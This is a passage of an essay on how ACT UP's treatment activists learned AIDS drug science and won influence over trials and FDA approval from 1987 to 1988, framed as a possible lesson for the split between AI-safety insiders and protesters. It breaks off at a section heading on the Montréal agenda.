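# How AIDS treatment activists became lay experts, why they split from ACT UP in 1992, and what the split shows about AI safety

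## AIDS drugs, the agencies that controlled them, and ACT UP

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) is a protest group that began in New York in March 1987, when doctors had almost nothing to offer people with AIDS. It became famous for its demonstrations, but some of its members also taught themselves the science of AIDS drugs. By 1991 they had won seats on committees that advised the US government on drug approval and ran its drug trials. In January 1992 about a dozen of them left to found the Treatment Action Group (TAG). The split raised the question of whether a movement does better when its experts work inside institutions or stay with the protesters outside.

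People who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have divided in a similar way. Some work with governments and the companies that build AI systems, and others protest against them. They can look to the AIDS case for guidance because it is older and its outcome is known, but how much guidance it offers depends on the details. AIDS killed most patients within a few years, and two federal agencies controlled the drugs against it.

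### HIV and AIDS in 1987

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, attacks CD4 cells, the white blood cells that prompt the rest of the immune system to destroy germs. Someone who loses enough of them becomes vulnerable to opportunistic infections, which rarely trouble healthy people. A common one in the 1980s was Pneumocystis pneumonia (PCP), a lung infection. AIDS, acquired immunodeficiency syndrome, is the last and most serious stage of HIV infection. Because it usually takes years to develop, many more people have HIV than AIDS. In September 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Manufacturer Reduces Price of AZT by 20%* reported that about 1.5 million Americans were infected and about 50,000 had fully developed AIDS.

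A blood test, the CD4 count, tracks the damage. Healthy adults have between 500 and 1,200 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, and a person with HIV whose count falls to 200 or below has AIDS, according to MedlinePlus' *CD4 Lymphocyte Count*. In 1987, doctors instead diagnosed AIDS mainly from the illnesses a patient had developed. A count under 200 became part of the official US definition only on 1 January 1993, according to *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition on AIDS Case Reporting*, from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks diseases. The count was still useful before then because researchers could measure it in people who did not yet feel ill.

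The outlook after an AIDS diagnosis was very poor. *Survival with the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1987) followed 5,833 people in New York City diagnosed before 1986. About 49% were alive after one year and about 15% after five. Survival varied widely between groups. White gay men in their early thirties whose only sign of AIDS was Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that causes lesions on the body, had an 80% chance of surviving the first year. Black women who had caught the virus by injecting drugs did particularly badly.

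Survival with AIDS was improving, but slowly. *Survival and Mortality Patterns of an Acquired-Immunodeficiency-Syndrome (AIDS) Cohort in New-York-State* (Chang et al., 1993) found that median survival among patients outside New York City rose from 5.3 months for those diagnosed before 1984 to 13.2 months for those diagnosed in 1987–1989. Even with the longer survival, a drug that needed three more years to reach pharmacies would come too late for most people who already had AIDS.

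### AZT and the trial behind it

The first AIDS drug to reach patients was zidovudine, better known as AZT. A researcher at the Michigan Cancer Foundation had developed it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. HIV reproduces by copying its genes into DNA inside a human cell. AZT resembles one of DNA's building blocks, and when it is added in place of that building block, the copying stops before the DNA is complete.

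A drug that stops a virus in the laboratory may do nothing for patients, or may harm them. Giving it to some patients and watching them is not enough to find out, because nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Patients who are well enough to seek out a new drug may live longer anyway. In a randomised placebo-controlled trial, researchers assign each participant by chance to either the drug or a placebo, an inactive capsule that looks the same. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, severity of illness and even things that no one has thought to measure. If one group does much better, the cause is either the drug or luck, and researchers can calculate how likely it is that luck alone would produce such a large difference.

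*The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) describes the decisive trial of AZT. Its 282 participants either had AIDS and had recently had PCP, or had advanced AIDS-related complex, a condition that often comes shortly before AIDS. The researchers grouped them by CD4 count, to spread the sickest evenly between the two arms of the trial, and then randomly assigned 145 to AZT and 137 to placebo. Everyone took a capsule every four hours. The trial was also "double blind", which, as Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids* explained, meant that neither the patients nor the doctors treating them knew which capsules held the drug, so hopes and expectations could not affect the results.

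Nineteen people in the placebo group (about 14%) died during the trial, compared with one person in the AZT group (less than 1%). The groups were nearly equal in size, so if AZT had done nothing, each of the 20 deaths would have been about as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of getting no more than one head in 20 tosses is roughly one in 50,000, so luck was not a serious explanation for the difference. Fewer people also developed opportunistic infections on AZT (24) than on placebo (45).

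These results ended the trial early. *FDA OKs AIDS Drug That Can Prolong Patients’ Lives*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the FDA agreed it would be immoral to keep withholding the drug from people on placebo. Only 27 of the 282 participants had completed the planned 24 weeks, so the trial showed that AZT kept people alive over a few months but not what happened after that. CD4 counts rose in the people taking AZT, but among those with AIDS they had dropped back to their starting level after 12 weeks, an early sign of trouble.

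The trial also shows why this method later caused conflict. The method gives a clear answer because some very sick people go without the drug, and when researchers compare deaths, they have no result until some participants die. Researchers saw this as necessary for finding out which drugs worked. A patient with a year to live could reasonably disagree and want the drug immediately, whether through a trial or outside one.

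The FDA approved AZT on 19 March 1987 (Park, 2017, *AIDS Drug AZT*), and the government announced the approval the next day. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, expected a typical patient's supply to cost between $7,000 and $10,000 a year. It defended the price by saying that some other rare drugs cost as much and that AZT would often be cheaper than the hospital care it replaced. Congress and the health department helped patients pay through a $30 million federal programme that began soon after approval, according to *AZT Program Launches With Awards of $30 Million*. In September 1989, while ACT UP was protesting about the price, Burroughs Wellcome lowered it by 20%. The average patient with AIDS had been paying about $8,000 a year.

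### What the FDA and the NIH each decided

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. The company normally runs or pays for the trials and submits the results, and the agency's scientists judge whether these show that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA often also asks a committee of outside experts for a recommendation, which it can reject. One such committee endorsed AZT in January 1987, two months before the FDA approved it.

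The FDA's authority starts well before that final decision, because a company needs its permission to give an unapproved drug to people at all. Patients who want a drug early therefore depend on the agency. It allowed fairly wide early access to AZT, and about 4,500 people were already taking the drug under a special plan when it was approved. The review took less than four months, one of the shortest on record, according to the Public Health Service's *Approval of AZT* (1987). A drug with weaker evidence could not count on the same early access or quick review.

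The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and run public medical research. They strongly influence which treatments researchers study, but they do not decide what companies may sell. One institute, the National Cancer Institute, tested AZT against HIV in February 1985 and found that it worked in the laboratory. Another, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), oversaw AIDS drug trials through a network of researchers called the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG). The group's committees chose which drugs to test and wrote the rules on who could take part.

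*Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reports one of the network's trials. The AZT trial of 1986 had enrolled people who were already very ill, and the ACTG wanted to know whether the drug would also help people with HIV who had no symptoms but had a CD4 count below 500. Burroughs Wellcome stood to make a lot of money if it did. When findings in 1989 suggested that early treatment helped, the Los Angeles Times estimated that the market for AZT could grow to about 600,000 people.

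This division of work gave activists two targets with different powers. Those who wanted immediate access to an experimental drug had to persuade the FDA, while those who thought researchers were neglecting opportunistic infections had to persuade the NIH. Persuading the NIH was harder because it required an opinion about which experiments were worth doing.

### How ACT UP made decisions

ACT UP grew out of a speech that the writer Larry Kramer gave on 10 March 1987 at the Lesbian and Gay Community Services Center in Greenwich Village. He challenged his audience to form a group that would confront the people in charge. Kramer had helped found Gay Men's Health Crisis, which provides services to people with AIDS, but had fallen out with it because he wanted it to turn to politics. The new group met two days after the speech. On 24 March it protested on Wall Street against drug company profits,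 and police arrested 17 people.

Over the next four years, thousands of people joined and more than 70 chapters formed around the world, according to the New York Public Library's *ACT UP New York records*. The New York chapter, which most people just call ACT UP, was the first, but it had no authority over the others.

ACT UP had little formal authority over its own members either. "The floor", meaning whoever came to the Center on a Monday night, made the decisions. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *ACT UP Meetings* describes sessions that started at seven and often lasted until eleven, in which two facilitators, elected by members for six months at a time, followed a loose version of parliamentary procedure. For a while in 1990 and 1991, the crowd outgrew the room and the meetings moved to a larger hall. Each meeting opened with a facilitator reading a statement that described the group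 as "united in anger and committed to direct action to end the AIDS crisis". United in Anger's *The Structure of ACT UP*, a study guide to a documentary about the group, compares these words to a creed.

Peter Staley, who chaired the fundraising committee, recalled in MEAction's *How was ACT UP organized?* that up to 900 people came to meetings at the peak. They decided by majority vote on every demonstration and press release, on changes to the group's structure and on any spending above a few thousand dollars. Staley thought requiring consensus would have paralysed the group, and he remembered most votes as lopsided. Almost nothing restricted who could vote. Fight Back's *Glossary of Terms*, a guide for people re-enacting the meeting of 13 March 1989, mentions only a request that newcomers wait until their third meeting.

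Several hundred people could not draft a press release or plan a sit-in together, so committees prepared proposals and brought them to the full meeting. Some committees handled media, fundraising, outreach and the logistics of demonstrations. Others represented people whom the membership might overlook. The Majority Action Committee pressed the group to work on issues affecting people of colour, who made up most people with AIDS, and the Women's Caucus and the Housing Caucus did the same for women and for homeless people. A Coordinating Committee, with a representative from each committee, set the agenda and dealt with administration.

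Affinity groups were a looser arrangement of five to twenty people, often friends, who demonstrated together under names like the Delta Queens and Surrender Dorothy. Some lasted for years. Ordower, in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization*, calls them the core of ACT UP and stresses that they organised actions independently, but the New York Public Library says that the group's planned demonstrations needed the floor's approval in advance. Both can be right. The agenda for 13 March 1989 included a request from an affinity group, Seeing Red, to put the ACT UP logo on its posters. It seems to have been possible for members to do a good deal on their own initiative, but they needed the floor's permission to use ACT UP's name.

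One of these committees, the Treatment and Data Committee, had started as the Issues Committee. It studied AIDS research and the drug-approval process and explained both to everyone else, so that protesters would know what to demand. Fight Back lists 20 members in early 1989, almost none of whom had any medical or scientific training, and rates many of them as equal in knowledge to career scientists. Fight Back is sympathetic to the activists and may overstate their knowledge, but researchers did come to take some of them seriously.

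Many on the committee saw effective drugs as the only real hope of ending the epidemic. Their shorthand for the goal was "drugs into bodies", and some objected when ACT UP put its energy into anything else. This potentially put them at odds with members who wanted more attention to housing, or to women and people of colour. ACT UP's members also decided on the committee's proposals by open vote, as they did on everyone else's, even though the committee's work took months of study to follow.

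In 1989, however, ACT UP's experts and protesters overlapped. Mark Harrington and Jim Eigo, who read trial protocols and also sat down in the road at protests, belonged to both the Treatment and Data Committee and Wave 3, an affinity group known for civil disobedience. They also took part in Surrender Dorothy's campaign of following New York City's health commissioner to his public appearances.

### Chronology, 1987–1996

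| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1987 | ACT UP holds its first meeting in New York. |
| 19 March 1987 | The FDA approves AZT, the first drug for AIDS. |
| 11 October 1988 | About 1,000 people from ACT UP and allied groups protest at FDA headquarters in Maryland. |
| June 1989 | ACT UP protests at the Fifth International Conference on AIDS in Montréal. |
| 1989 | Anthony Fauci of the NIH backs "parallel track", a scheme to give experimental drugs to patients who cannot join a trial. |
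| May 1990 | ACT UP demonstrates at the NIH. |
| June 1990 | The Treatment and Data Committee publishes its own agenda for AIDS research. |
| January 1991 | ACT UP interrupts a national television news programme and holds a "Day of Desperation" in New York. |
| January 1992 | Members of the Treatment and Data Committee leave ACT UP and found TAG. |
| January 1993 | The CDC widens the official definition of AIDS. |
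| December 1995 | The FDA approves saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs, the protease inhibitors. |
| 1996 | AIDS deaths in the United States fall for the first time as better drug treatment spreads. |

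## How activists learned the science and became credible to researchers

Members of the Treatment and Data Committee began learning the science through drug trials. Hardly any of them had studied science, and working through textbooks from the beginning would have taken years that some did not expect to have. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), which draws on interviews with activists, researchers and officials, describes how an activist would often begin with the protocol of a trial that was looking for participants. The protocol sets out who may join, what they will take and what the researchers will measure. To understand it, the activist had to find out how the drug was supposed to work, which meant learning how HIV reproduces and damages the immune system. The activist then learned how drugs were tested and approved, including what the drug companies and the government's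 advisory committees did.

G'dali Braverman, a San Francisco activist, called this way of learning "ass backwards", but it suited activists because it tied each piece of science to a decision they might influence. Someone who read that a trial would admit only people with a CD4 count below 500, for example, would want to know what CD4 cells do, why the researchers had chosen 500 and who could make them change it. But people who learned this way could know a great deal about one drug and still have large gaps elsewhere.

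Iris Long, the committee's teacher, had worked for twenty years as a pharmaceutical chemist before she joined ACT UP in 1987. According to Fight Back, she was older than most members, straight and married, and had not known any gay people before she came. POZ's *Iris Long* recounts that she brought the group information about clinical trials and possible treatments, and Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, writes that she soon became indispensable as a teacher of new members. She also gave reports at the group's meetings, and on 13 March 1989 she was due to explain aerosolised pentamidine, an inhaled drug that prevents PCP. After Long died in April 2026, Gay City News reported that Anthony Fauci, the former director of NIAID, had called her the activists' "scientific North Star".

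Mark Harrington, who became one of the committee's leaders, was more typical. He had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing scripts for a film company when he discovered ACT UP. His father had subscribed to *Scientific American*, and Harrington thought that reading it as a boy had kept him from finding science intimidating. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary that went out to ACT UP's members, so people who had not done the reading could follow the discussion. The committee also read a lot together. Prospect, a British magazine, describes a sort of "science club" that got through virtually every paper published on HIV, though that may be an exaggeration.

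Brenda Lein had a similar experience in San Francisco. At her first meeting of the local ACT UP's treatment committee, people used so many acronyms that she thought she would never understand them. Another member handed her a stack of papers about a foot high on a single protein that stimulates the body to make white blood cells. At first she understood none of it. After reading it about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with a lingo that anyone could pick up with enough exposure.

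Activists also taught each other how to tell good evidence from bad. In October 1987 Project Inform, a San Francisco organisation that published information on treatments, gave its readers a list of questions to ask about any new drug: who ran the study, which journal published it, how many people took part, what the researchers compared them with, and whether there was a plausible explanation of how the drug might work. Epstein points out that this advice was conventional, since scientists judge each other's papers in much the same way. These activists wanted drugs sooner than the FDA would allow, but they mostly agreed with researchers about what counted as evidence.

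Besides learning the science, activists had to convince researchers that they knew it. Epstein defines credibility as the ability to win support for a claim, have it accepted as authoritative, and come across as someone who can speak for science. Scientists usually get it from degrees, posts and publications. Activists had none of these, and Epstein identifies four tactics they used instead: they learned the language and culture of medicine, presented themselves as the representatives of patients, combined ethical arguments with arguments about research methods, and took sides in disputes that researchers were already having.

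### Talking like a researcher

Lein wore a mohawk, seven earrings in one ear and a ratty old jacket to meetings with researchers. She could see them concluding that she was a street activist who knew nothing. Once she started talking, many of them took her concerns seriously, if reluctantly. Epstein attributes this to the scientific norm of judging an argument on its merits, regardless of who makes it. Technical vocabulary mattered so much because the norm only helped people who could put their argument in technical terms.

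Researchers sometimes learned from the activists. Robert Levine, a Yale professor of medicine and an authority on research ethics, came to oppose the standard rules that kept people with abnormal laboratory results out of trials. He said the problem had not occurred to him until Harrington explained it.

Activists also made mistakes. Douglas Richman, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, and a member of the ACTG, remembered Harrington lecturing the researchers on cytomegalovirus (CMV), a virus that can blind people with AIDS. The lecture was so inaccurate that Richman "would have punished a medical student for" it. By 1994, when Epstein interviewed him, Richman considered Harrington a very sophisticated and important contributor. Fauci said that year that some activists had "no idea what the hell they're talking about", while others were "brilliant, and even more so than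 some of the scientists". John Phair, a former chair of the ACTG's executive committee, said that within this limited area he would put the activists up against many physicians, including some who treated AIDS.

These compliments should be discounted somewhat, because Fauci, Richman and Phair had worked with the activists for years by then and had reasons to stay on good terms. Epstein accepts that the praise may have been partly tactical, but adds that officials flatter only people who matter to them. Richman's story is harder to discount because it is not all praise and describes someone getting better at a task Richman was qualified to judge.

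The same story suggests that technical fluency alone does not explain the activists' credibility. Harrington gave his bad lecture at the first meeting of the Community Constituency Group, the body through which activists took part in the ACTG's work. He therefore already had access to the researchers, and they kept listening long enough for him to improve. Unlike a medical student who performed that badly, he could threaten a demonstration and claim to speak for the patients the ACTG wanted to recruit.

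### Why researchers needed patients to cooperate

A clinical trial depends on enough people joining, and on those people taking what the researchers give them and nothing that the protocol forbids. AIDS trials in the late 1980s had trouble with both.

Participants who break the rules can ruin a trial even when they intend no harm. Suppose a drug cuts the proportion of participants who die from 20% to 10%. If half the people in the placebo group secretly get the drug elsewhere, deaths in that group fall to about 15%. This halves the difference the researchers are looking for, so they would need more than three times as many participants to be equally sure that it was not due to chance. If they do not know about the cheating, they may conclude that a useful drug hardly works.

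Martin Delaney, who ran Project Inform, told the Infectious Diseases Society of America in 1988 that patients across the country were breaking the rules of drug trials. Patients were taking other treatments on the side, and some cheated or paid bribes to get into a study. Participants pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. Others dropped out when they discovered that they were on placebo. Delaney blamed the policy of making trials the only way to get a new drug. Researchers had defended this policy by saying that nobody would volunteer for a trial if the drug were available elsewhere. Delaney argued that it was filling trials with desperate people who had every reason to break the rules, and that if those people could get the drug another way, the remaining volunteers would be more willing to follow the protocol.

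Delaney was campaigning for wider access to drugs, so he had an interest in making the problem sound severe. But Fauci, who had attended that meeting, came to largely agree with him the following year. He said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials.

Some trials struggled to recruit because of their entry rules. In 1990, Jim Eigo of the Treatment and Data Committee told a meeting of trial specialists about a New York site testing ddI, a drug related to AZT. The researchers there had screened 150 people with AIDS and found three eligible. Many people with AIDS took several medicines at once for different infections, so a rule that excluded anyone on other medication could exclude nearly everybody.

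Activists could help with all this because they knew what patients would put up with. Fauci said they probably had "a better feel for what a workable trial was than the investigators". They could also explain trials to patients in terms they trusted. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP produced a booklet that described how drug approval worked and listed questions to ask before joining a study. She thought participants usually broke the rules because doctors had failed to explain the trial or win them over. Many researchers had treated this as a problem of managing difficult patients.

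Richman denied that researchers had been ignorant of all this. He said that he and his colleagues talked to patients, and that the nurses at the study centres spent all their time with patients and knew which protocols made them unhappy. He was probably right that a good study centre already had much of the information. However, a nurse who relayed a complaint had no standing to insist on a change, and patients had less reason to believe her if she said a trial was worth joining.

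This gave activists leverage over the trials. Epstein calls them an "obligatory passage point", a term from the sociologist of science Bruno Latour, meaning that researchers had to go through them to get what they wanted. Activists also depended on the researchers, since they wanted the trials to succeed just as much. A boycott would have delayed the drugs they were asking for, so the best use of their leverage was to bargain over how a trial would run.

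The activists' influence over researchers also depended on the belief that they spoke for patients, which was open to doubt. Donald Abrams, a gay researcher who ran AIDS trials in San Francisco, asked what right they had to represent the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, who had been active in San Francisco's ACT UP, later said that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 members of ACT UP in New York and found that most did not have HIV. Many had lovers and friends who did, and they may have had a very good understanding of what patients wanted. But drug users in the Bronx and women in Newark were also dying of AIDS, and nobody had elected the activists to speak for them.

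### Fairer trials and better data

Activists had an ethical case for most of their demands, which worked well in newspapers and at protests. But researchers could answer that a trial exists to produce knowledge, and that being kinder to its participants might mean worse treatment for later patients. Activists were most persuasive when they could show that the fairer trial would also produce better knowledge. Epstein's main example is the demand for more diverse trial populations.

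The people in federally funded AIDS trials did not look much like the people with AIDS. In 1989 Robert Steinbrook of the Los Angeles Times obtained figures from NIAID under the Freedom of Information Act, and New York activists presented further figures on women in 1991. Epstein gives both sets:

| Group | Share of US AIDS cases | Share of participants in ACTG trials |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino people | 42% | 20% |
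| People who injected drugs | 28% | 11% |
| Women | 9.8% | 6.7% |

Activists thought the true gap for women was larger because the official definition of AIDS left out some illnesses that HIV causes in women.

These gaps had several causes. Five of the thirteen cities with the most AIDS cases had no ACTG unit. Researchers expected people who injected drugs to miss appointments, so they seldom recruited them. Until 1986, NIH rules kept women who might become pregnant out of trials to avoid harm to a fetus and the lawsuits that might follow. Many protocols continued to exclude these women after the rules changed.

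The ethical argument was that places in trials should be shared fairly, because a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. For decades, debates about research ethics in the United States had been about protecting people from experiments, but activists were now claiming a right to take part in them. The scientific argument was that doctors would give an approved drug to all kinds of patients, so they needed to know how it affected each kind. A trial that enrolled only white men could not show whether women needed the same dose.

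Researchers who preferred a uniform group of participants now had to defend a policy that looked unfair and gave doctors less useful results, and few wanted to. In fiscal year 1988, 82% of new participants in ACTG trials were white, and by 1994 56% were. The ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1. Activism does not explain all of this change, partly because the epidemic was increasingly affecting black and Latino people and people who injected drugs. But the minutes of the ACTG's executive committee record Daniel Hoth, a NIAID official, telling researchers that the group was under "a great deal of political pressure" on the issue. Hoth's remark is better evidence than later recollections because he was speaking privately to colleagues at the time.

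The two arguments did not fit together quite as well as activists suggested, because the ethical one assumed that people wanted to be in trials. Many black Americans did not, and they had good reason. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated so that it could observe the disease. Offering more trial places would not by itself bring in people who distrusted the researchers.

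The scientific argument also had a gap. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drug division, pointed out that patients differ in countless ways, and that there was no reason to assume in advance that race and sex were the ones that would affect how a drug worked. In 1994, Fauci said that researchers could find out whether a drug acts against the virus at all by testing it on people from one wealthy corner of Manhattan, but that they would have to test it in different groups to learn how best to use it in each.

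Even then, a trial needs enough people from each group to support conclusions about that group. In 1991 researchers at the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that AZT seemed to work differently in white and minority patients. They had enrolled too few black and Latino patients to analyse either group separately, so they had combined them as "minority", and the result showed little about how either group would fare.

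### The dispute over "fastidious" and "pragmatic" trials

Others had complained that trials were too strict before activists did. In a 1983 medical journal article, Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale's medical school, described two opposing views of clinical trials. Researchers with what he called the "fastidious" view want a clean answer, so they choose participants who are as alike as possible and try to remove anything that might confuse the result. Those with the "pragmatic" view want an answer that doctors can use, so they think a trial should resemble ordinary medical practice, in which patients vary, take several drugs at once and do not always fit a diagnosis neatly.

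Levine discussed the distinction in a book in 1986, and by 1988 it had reached *AIDS Treatment News*, a newsletter that John James, a former computer programmer, edited in San Francisco. Because the distinction came from a respected authority on trials, activists could now say they were supporting one established scientific position against another. Before, they might have seemed to be asking scientists to lower their standards.

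Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a CMV infection of the retina and wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. The researchers turned him down because the protocol excluded anyone who had already tried another drug for the condition. The rule was meant to prevent bias, since the earlier drug might have caused any change in a participant's eyes.

Sutton said in the gay press in 1989, shortly before he died, that the idea of clean data terrified him because it punished people for trying to treat their illness early. His roommate had decided to put off treatment so that he would still qualify when a better trial came along. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said. The researchers' rule had unintentionally given people a reason to leave a dangerous infection untreated.

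Whether the rule was necessary is partly a statistical question. Random assignment should put similar numbers of people who have taken an earlier drug in each group, so that drug should not favour one group over the other. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, used this reasoning to argue that participants in randomised trials could safely take other medicines, such as those that prevent PCP. He also saw no statistical reason to exclude people for abnormal laboratory results. Patients like them would eventually take the drug being tested, and doctors needed to know whether they could tolerate it.

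The fastidious side was right that when participants vary more, their results vary more, which makes a real difference between the drug and the placebo harder to see. A pragmatic trial therefore often needs more people, which takes more money and time. Paul Volberding, who led AIDS research at a San Francisco hospital, saw a trade-off between strict rules, which make a trial efficient, and broad ones, which make its findings apply to more patients. But an efficient design saves no time if only three people in 150 can join. Strict rules were preventing some AIDS trials around 1990 from filling up, so broader rules were probably the better choice.

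The alliance between activists and statisticians began in June 1989, when Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the ACTG's trials at NIAID, went looking for ACT UP's research agenda at the Montréal conference. The men handing it out wore muscle shirts and earrings, and she was almost afraid to approach them. She covered the margins with notes, many of them about what the activists had failed to understand, but she found other parts so sensible that she was surprised the ACTG was not already doing what the activists proposed. She took the agenda back to a working group of government statisticians and, with Fauci's agreement, invited activists to join the group's meetings.

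The statisticians gained allies who could pressure the researchers running the trials. Smith recalled that statisticians "had been trying to say a lot of these things for years". The activists now had statisticians to learn from as well. In 1988 they had written that giving a placebo to seriously ill people was always unethical, but Byar persuaded some of them that a short placebo trial was sometimes the quickest way to find out whether a drug worked. By 1991 Eigo accepted this.

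In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that supported much of what the activists had asked for. In one, Byar and other leading statisticians called for more flexible entry rules and wanted patients' organisations to help plan trials. In the other, Thomas Merigan, an ACTG researcher at Stanford, wrote that entry rules should be as broad as scientifically possible and that no participant should go without treatment for opportunistic infections.

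Activists had moved existing ideas from one branch of medicine to another, with the help of people who already believed in them. Cancer researchers already used many of these methods. When Byar's colleagues told him that his article contained nothing new, he replied that "if they knew it, they weren't using it". Activists had no comparable success when they argued for ideas that no established camp would defend.

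In 1989, Delaney's group, Project Inform, ran its own study of Compound Q, a drug extracted from a Chinese cucumber. The study had 42 participants in three cities and no placebo group. Two participants went into comas during the study. Delaney presented cautiously optimistic results the next year and argued that testing the drug under real-world conditions was a strength. But a pragmatic trial can admit all sorts of patients and still randomly assign them to a drug or a placebo, which Project Inform did not do. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared the approach to black magic. Delaney defended it, but admitted that finding answers took "a lot longer" than he had thought.

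### How much depended on education, money and connections

Epstein describes four tactics that successful activists used, but he does not claim that anyone else could have done the same. The leading treatment activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, as were most of the researchers they dealt with. Eigo, who had a background in the arts, called the activists "displaced intellectuals from other fields". They were used to reading difficult material and arguing with people in authority.

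ACT UP's wider membership had similar advantages. In Elbaz's survey, 80% of members were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study. More than half had taken part in demonstrations before joining. By the end of 1988 the group had a budget of $300,000, much more than most patients' groups could raise in under two years.

They could also build on what gay men and lesbians had already organised. Gay men in New York and San Francisco had newspapers, political clubs and a fund-raising network, so they didn't have to go looking for other patients, as someone campaigning about heart disease would. Their friends included doctors, nurses and scientists. Gay activists had argued with the medical profession before, and in the 1970s had helped to get homosexuality removed from the official list of psychiatric illnesses. Many of the women in the movement had learned from feminist health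 campaigns of the same decade to question what doctors told them.

By 1988 people in these networks sometimes knew more than ordinary doctors. The director of a New York buyers' club, which imported unapproved drugs for patients, had trained as an opera singer. He said that ten physicians a day were phoning him for advice.

Earlier health movements suggest how unusual this was. Cancer patients who wanted laetrile, an unapproved drug, won public hearings in the 1970s and took their case to the Supreme Court. Feminist health groups changed how many women dealt with their doctors. Neither movement had much influence on how researchers designed their studies. This fits the view that AIDS activists succeeded because they were better educated and better organised, but the nature of the disease also mattered. HIV infected many people in their twenties and thirties, and a blood test could detect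 it years before they fell ill, so they had both time to learn the science while they were still well and a strong reason to learn it quickly.

These advantages probably explain who became a lay expert better than why researchers listened. Physicists, for example, mostly ignore well-educated outsiders who have strong opinions about physics. Medicine is easier for outsiders to enter, because patients meet doctors all the time and politicians take an interest in health. Clinical trials are particularly open, since the patients are part of the experiment and know things about it that the researchers do not.

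Outsiders could also run trials themselves. In May 1987 the activist Michael Callen asked Fauci to recommend pentamidine for preventing PCP, and Fauci refused because there was no data showing that it worked. Back in New York, Callen told the board of the Community Research Initiative, a group that organised studies through local doctors, that they would have to test it themselves. FDA officials later visited the group's offices to inspect its methods and records. In 1989 the agency approved inhaled pentamidine based on the group's study and one by community doctors in San Francisco. This was the first time it had approved a drug using only research from outside the usual institutions. Bernard Bihari, a doctor on the board, said that doing good science had established their credibility. This doesn't quite fit any of Epstein's four tactics, because the group won the argument by producing the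 data that Fauci had said was missing.

Activists had much less influence in parts of AIDS research that did not depend on patients' cooperation. Epstein compares the treatment debates with the long public argument over whether HIV causes AIDS, which laypeople helped to keep going but which did little to change scientists' minds. The comparison is imperfect because the laypeople who doubted HIV were wrong, and often were not the ones who had mastered trial design. Basic research, the laboratory study of how the virus causes disease, is a fairer comparison because some of the same treatment activists turned to it in the early 1990s. By 1994 a few of them were observing work in the NIH's immunology laboratories. Epstein doubted that they had any special knowledge to contribute there, and the scientists did not need them to fill a trial.

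## From demonstrations to committee seats at the FDA and NIH

On 11 October 1988, ACT UP protested about drug approval at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Activists blamed several agencies for the shortage of AIDS drugs, but the FDA was the one that could release them, and it had approved only AZT so far. *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), an article from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, lists the protesters' demands. They wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner once there was evidence that they were safe and likely to work. They also wanted trials to include a wider range of patients, insurers to pay for experimental treatment, and researchers to compare each new drug with an existing drug or another experimental one instead of a placebo.

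ACT UP gave the demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on how the FDA approved drugs, so that anyone on the picket line could explain the demands to a reporter. Before the protest, its Media Committee prepared a press kit and put journalists in touch with members. At the protest, demonstrators lined up with placards naming their home states, and reporters ran to find someone from their own area to interview.

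Estimates of the crowd range from just over 1,000 to 1,500, the figure in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Some people lay on the steps under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Peter Staley climbed the front of the building to hang a banner. Police arrested about 175 people, most for loitering.

Within a week the FDA announced a faster route to approval. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991) describes the three phases of human trials that a new drug normally went through. Phase 1 took about a year and tested safety and dosage in up to 50 people. Phase 2 took two years or more and began to test whether the drug worked, in 100 to 300 patients. Phase 3 took about three years and involved hundreds or thousands of patients, enough to reveal some of the less common side effects. Under the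 new plan, a drug for a life-threatening disease could skip phase 3 if phase 2 showed that it improved survival or prevented irreversible harm, which could save two or three years. The FDA had already approved AZT without a phase 3 trial.

The protest probably deserves less credit for the October plan than Staley gave it in 2023, when he said the FDA "caved to almost all of our demands within nine months". *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi 1991), a case study based on interviews with people involved, traces the plan partly to pressure from patients and partly to a presidential task force on deregulation, chaired by Vice President George Bush. Drug companies had complained about slow approvals for years, and the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, wanted to speed them up. The agency is unlikely to have worked out a new approval process in the few days after the demonstration, though the protest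 may have hurried the announcement.

Some conservatives also agreed with ACT UP. On the day of the protest, Staley appeared on the CNN debate show *Crossfire*, where the right-wing commentator Pat Buchanan told him that someone with AIDS who wanted to take a drug should be allowed to. The Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, which favoured less regulation in general, supported the activists.

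Martin Delaney of Project Inform said of the plan, "We got a nickel when we needed a dollar." It didn't help patients who needed an unapproved drug that autumn, and it gave activists no say in the agency's decisions.

### The Montréal agenda

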